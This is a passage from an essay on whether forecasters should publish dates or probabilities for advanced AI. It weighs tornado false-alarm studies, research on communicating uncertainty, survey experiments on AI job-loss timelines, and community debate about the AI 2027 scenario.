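The strongest evidence for the effect comes from deaths and injuries. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. They estimated that when the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal. However, they did not observe whether people had ignored the warnings.

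Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of each event what they had done. A county's actual false-alarm ratio predicted whether residents took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. This suggests that a poor record can affect behaviour even when people cannot describe it accurately.

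*Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found almost the opposite in four surveys of 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States. On average, participants lived in counties where nearly nine in ten warnings were false. Neither the actual false alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take it. Perhaps people who follow warnings closely both notice the false alarms and respond to the next alert.

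The evidence is too mixed to support a rule that failed warnings destroy trust. Many people keep heeding a warning service that is wrong most of the time. But if Simmons and Sutter are right, the loss of trust can be large enough to cause deaths.

A missed AI date could do more damage than a false tornado warning. Sheltering from a tornado takes only a few minutes, the danger is familiar, and the official service that issued the warning may get one right within the year. Someone who believes a near date for AI may change careers or support expensive laws, then wait decades to learn whether the forecaster was right. But AI dates come from many rival forecasters, so people can blame one without rejecting the rest.

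People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. According to Lim and colleagues, some people in the 2015 study considered a tornado that formed but changed direction a near miss. AI forecasts leave even more room for argument. If AI has taken over most programming by the end of 2027 but nobody has built a superintelligence, some readers will call *AI 2027* a false alarm and others will call it nearly right.

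Staying quiet can reduce trust too. Lim and colleagues cite research in which tornadoes that arrived without a warning reduced trust in the National Weather Service, as false alarms did. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and the length of notice affected casualties about equally, so the service could not save lives just by warning more readily. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons saw merit in reducing false alarms even if forecasters missed some storms and gave shorter notice. Lias's policy involves a similar trade-off, but nobody has the data to tell whether it is worthwhile for AI.

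Distrust can also spread from one subject to another. Valentine describes parents who heard in their youth that the air would become unbreathable by the 1970s and that a population collapse would soon destroy civilisation. When they later heard about the millennium bug, climate change and the Mayan calendar, their attitude was "This again." Two parents prove little about the public, but if their reaction is common, people will distrust even a group that never names a date because of the dates that others named.

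### Ranges and trust

Forecasters can also publish a range, but some fear that admitting so much uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 participants, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only a single figure, some also saw a numerical range, and the rest read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". All then rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

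| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| A single figure | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| A figure and a numerical range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| A figure and a verbal statement of uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small fall in trust from adding a range was not statistically significant in this experiment. Across the researchers' four online experiments combined, a range slightly reduced trust in the number, by 0.15 standard deviations, but had almost no effect on trust in the source. A verbal statement reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations. The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Giving the rate as "between 3.7% and 4.1%" did not measurably reduce their trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

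Some wording did not convey uncertainty. People who read "an estimated 116,000" considered the number no more uncertain than people who read only "116,000" did. Doubling the width of a range also made little difference, at least when readers had nothing to compare it with. A forecaster who writes "an estimated 2032" may therefore seem as certain as one who writes "2032", and readers may not notice how much wider a forty-year range is than a ten-year one.

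AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes that expressing uncertainty in numbers to the public "is fine". That is a reasonable reading of the experiments, which cover facts about the past and present. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) extended the work to the COVID-19 pandemic with an international sample of 10,519 people. They described growing evidence that openness about uncertainty does not undermine credibility.

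Unlike the figures in the 2020 experiments, a date for AI concerns the future, and a fair range for it may cover decades. The range for unemployment in the first experiment extended only about 5% either side of the estimate. The results suggest that giving a range reduces trust in a forecaster only slightly on the day of publication. Participants gave their ratings immediately, before anything could prove the number wrong, so the experiments did not test whether a range protects the forecaster if the forecast fails.

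### Telling people that AI is near

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how a predicted date affects people's opinions. They surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI to be capable of replacing workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group saw no date. All participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and reported how worried they were and which policies they supported.

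According to the study abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money to retrain workers. The three groups given a date were, when combined, somewhat more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but no more in favour of any policy. When the researchers analysed each date separately, only 2060 significantly increased worry about job loss. They suggested that people may have found the distant date more believable.

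This is evidence against the hope that a startling year will produce support for new laws. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* argues that if people expect human-level AI within five years, policymakers should expect more public support for AI legislation. The experiment does not quite refute that claim, because reading a short text with the dates hardly changed when participants expected automation to happen. People who came to believe in a near date might still want new laws.

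The study was also about jobs, and people may react differently to a warning about extinction. Participants answered questions only once, so the study cannot show what happens when the date passes. One version gave the year 2026, which is almost over. Questioning the same participants again could show whether those who read "2026" now trust AI experts less than those who read "2060", which would test Lias's argument directly.

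### Exhaustion and haste

A date can also change how people live and work, especially those who already take the danger seriously. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine compares two emergencies. People in a burning house should be alarmed, because a burst of effort may get them out. If the house is sinking into quicksand over several decades, the same alarm will frighten and exhaust them without getting them out. Valentine thought people worried about AI had spent about twenty years trying to frighten others into giving money or joining the work. The results included burnout, "ends justify the means" thinking, and people who saw no point in saving for retirement.

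Valentine suspected that childhood distress made some people see doom everywhere, but called this explanation hard to test. The argument about exhaustion does not depend on it. Garfinkel similarly worried that overstating risk could cause anxiety, lead people to neglect other dangers, and make the whole group seem irrational or even threatening.

Oliver Habryka objected to the choice of 2028. Most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought AGI would most likely arrive between 2032 and 2037, so they would learn very little from an uneventful 2028. Valentine had not known this, and had mostly heard people worry about the next few years. Even after being part of that community since 2011, Valentine had mistaken its most famous date for its usual view. Outsiders are even less likely to know what most forecasters think.

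Habryka agreed that the earliest forecasts get too much attention. He saw some reason to focus on them, since a near danger requires action now, but he also expected many people to conclude that the whole community had confidently predicted an early date. If the event came later, people would then fight over who had said what. He wanted somebody to write scenarios as vivid as *AI 2027* for later dates.

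Valentine also asked whether the short timeline in *AI 2027* was an honest forecast or had been chosen to scare people. Kokotajlo answered that he had honestly believed it. He now gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028, about a year later than he had thought a year earlier. This is a good answer to the suspicion of manipulation, at least in his own case, but it does not address the worry about exhaustion, because a sincere forecast can wear people out as much as a calculated one.

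The replies to Valentine's post suggest that people respond to dates very differently. One commenter agreed that burnout was real but thought Valentine had the order backwards, and that people should relax now and work hardest as the end approached. Another said he would work about equally hard if his expected date were five years earlier or fifteen years later. These are only anecdotes from people who chose to comment, but they show that belief in a near date doesn't always lead to panic.

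A near date can also make builders hurry, as the deadline in Yudkowsky's Plan was meant to do. Hurrying may save lives if the danger is real and the project is safe, but if either assumption is wrong, it leads people to take a risk they would otherwise have avoided.

Some plans hardly depend on the date. *Enough about AI timelines*, by the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that most changes in expected dates make no difference to someone with a strong plan. An indefinite pause on building more powerful AI would make sense to its supporters whether the danger was three years away or fifteen. The post also accepts that a good estimate can be worth making, to guide a person's own work and to reach the public. Other work depends much more on timing. A five-year training programme for safety researchers may be an excellent response to a danger fifteen years away, but it is a poor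 one if the danger is only two years away.

### Whether silence misleads

Someone who expects superhuman AI within about five years but tells the public only that "nobody knows when" is saying something true, but may still mislead people, because most will assume their own, later date. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) illustrates the difference with forecasts of when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

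If the experts keep quiet, that gap of seven to nine years remains. A person who found out in 2030 that they had privately expected the event that year would have good reason to be angry.

Planners also have a practical reason to want an estimate, and a probability is more useful to them than a year. Suppose a forecaster estimates a 20% chance of dangerous AI within three years. An agency that could spend $1 million on emergency procedures to prevent $20 million of damage should act, because the chance is above its 5% break-even point. Another agency that would have to spend $100 million to prevent $200 million of damage should wait, because its break-even point is 50%.

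The forecaster cannot give both agencies the right advice by naming a year. A date within three years would lead both to act, and a later date would lead both to wait. Lim and colleagues cite a similar argument that weather forecasters who give a yes-or-no forecast have to assume how many false alarms people will tolerate, while those who give a probability let people decide that for themselves. If the forecaster gives no estimate, each agency has to invent one.

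The duty not to mislead does not always require giving a date. Lias did not propose complete silence; he wanted to tell people that the event might well come in their lifetimes. Some people also have no number to reveal. Yudkowsky has called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", and he avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities because he feared the numbers would be worse than the intuitions. Such a person can still honestly say, "I think it is probably soon, but I don't trust any figure I could give you." That is less useful to a planner than a probability, but it corrects the impression that the danger is remote.

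Probabilities can mislead too. When a commenter suggested that *AI 2027* might have been drawing attention to about a 10% chance, Valentine replied that most people treat 10% as either "it won't happen" or "it will". If that is true, many readers will either take a careful probability as a firm date or ignore it. The probability would still help the agencies in the example, which have staff who can use it.

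### If the event comes early, on time or late

Suppose a forecaster gives the singularity a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2032 and 75% by the end of 2040. The forecaster could publish the median year, the middle half of the distribution, all three probabilities or nothing, and each choice fails in a different way.

| What the forecaster publishes | If it comes in 2028 | If it comes in 2032 | If it comes in 2045 |
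|---|---|---|---|
| "2032" | People who planned for 2032 are four years short | The forecaster looks brilliant, mostly by luck | People can cite the failure from 2033 onwards |
| "2030 to 2040" | People who took 2030 as the earliest date are unprepared | The forecast holds, but people who planned for 2040 are late | People can cite the failure from 2041 onwards |
| All three probabilities | People who prepared for a one-in-four chance are ready | People who waited for better than even odds may be late | The forecast allowed for this, but readers who remember only "2032" count a failure |
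| No date | Many people are unprepared, and the forecaster could have told them of the risk | Many people are still unprepared | No date has failed, but people may have stopped listening |

The point date is by far the most likely to be wrong. If the forecaster spreads the 25% evenly from the start of 2030 to the end of 2032, the event has only about an 8% chance of coming in 2032. The range has a 50% chance of being right. A wider range would be right more often, but it would give planners less information, and a miss would count more heavily against its author, as it did for Yudkowsky in 2020.

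Because the public suffers most if the event arrives earlier than forecast and the forecaster's reputation suffers most if it arrives later, a forecaster who thinks mainly about reputation will be too quick to stay silent or choose a distant date. Lias would answer that a late arrival also harms the public if people ignore the next warning. He has some support from the higher casualties in areas with many false tornado alarms. But a reputation can survive a missed date for years, as Garfinkel's complaint shows, and people who needed time to prepare cannot get it back after the event.

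Publishing probabilities does best in the table, but nobody can judge a forecaster from one event to which they gave a 25% chance. Forecasters can partly solve this by adding predictions that fall due sooner. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its three groups how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of that year. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Readers will be able to check these answers years before the groups' longer-term forecasts fall due.
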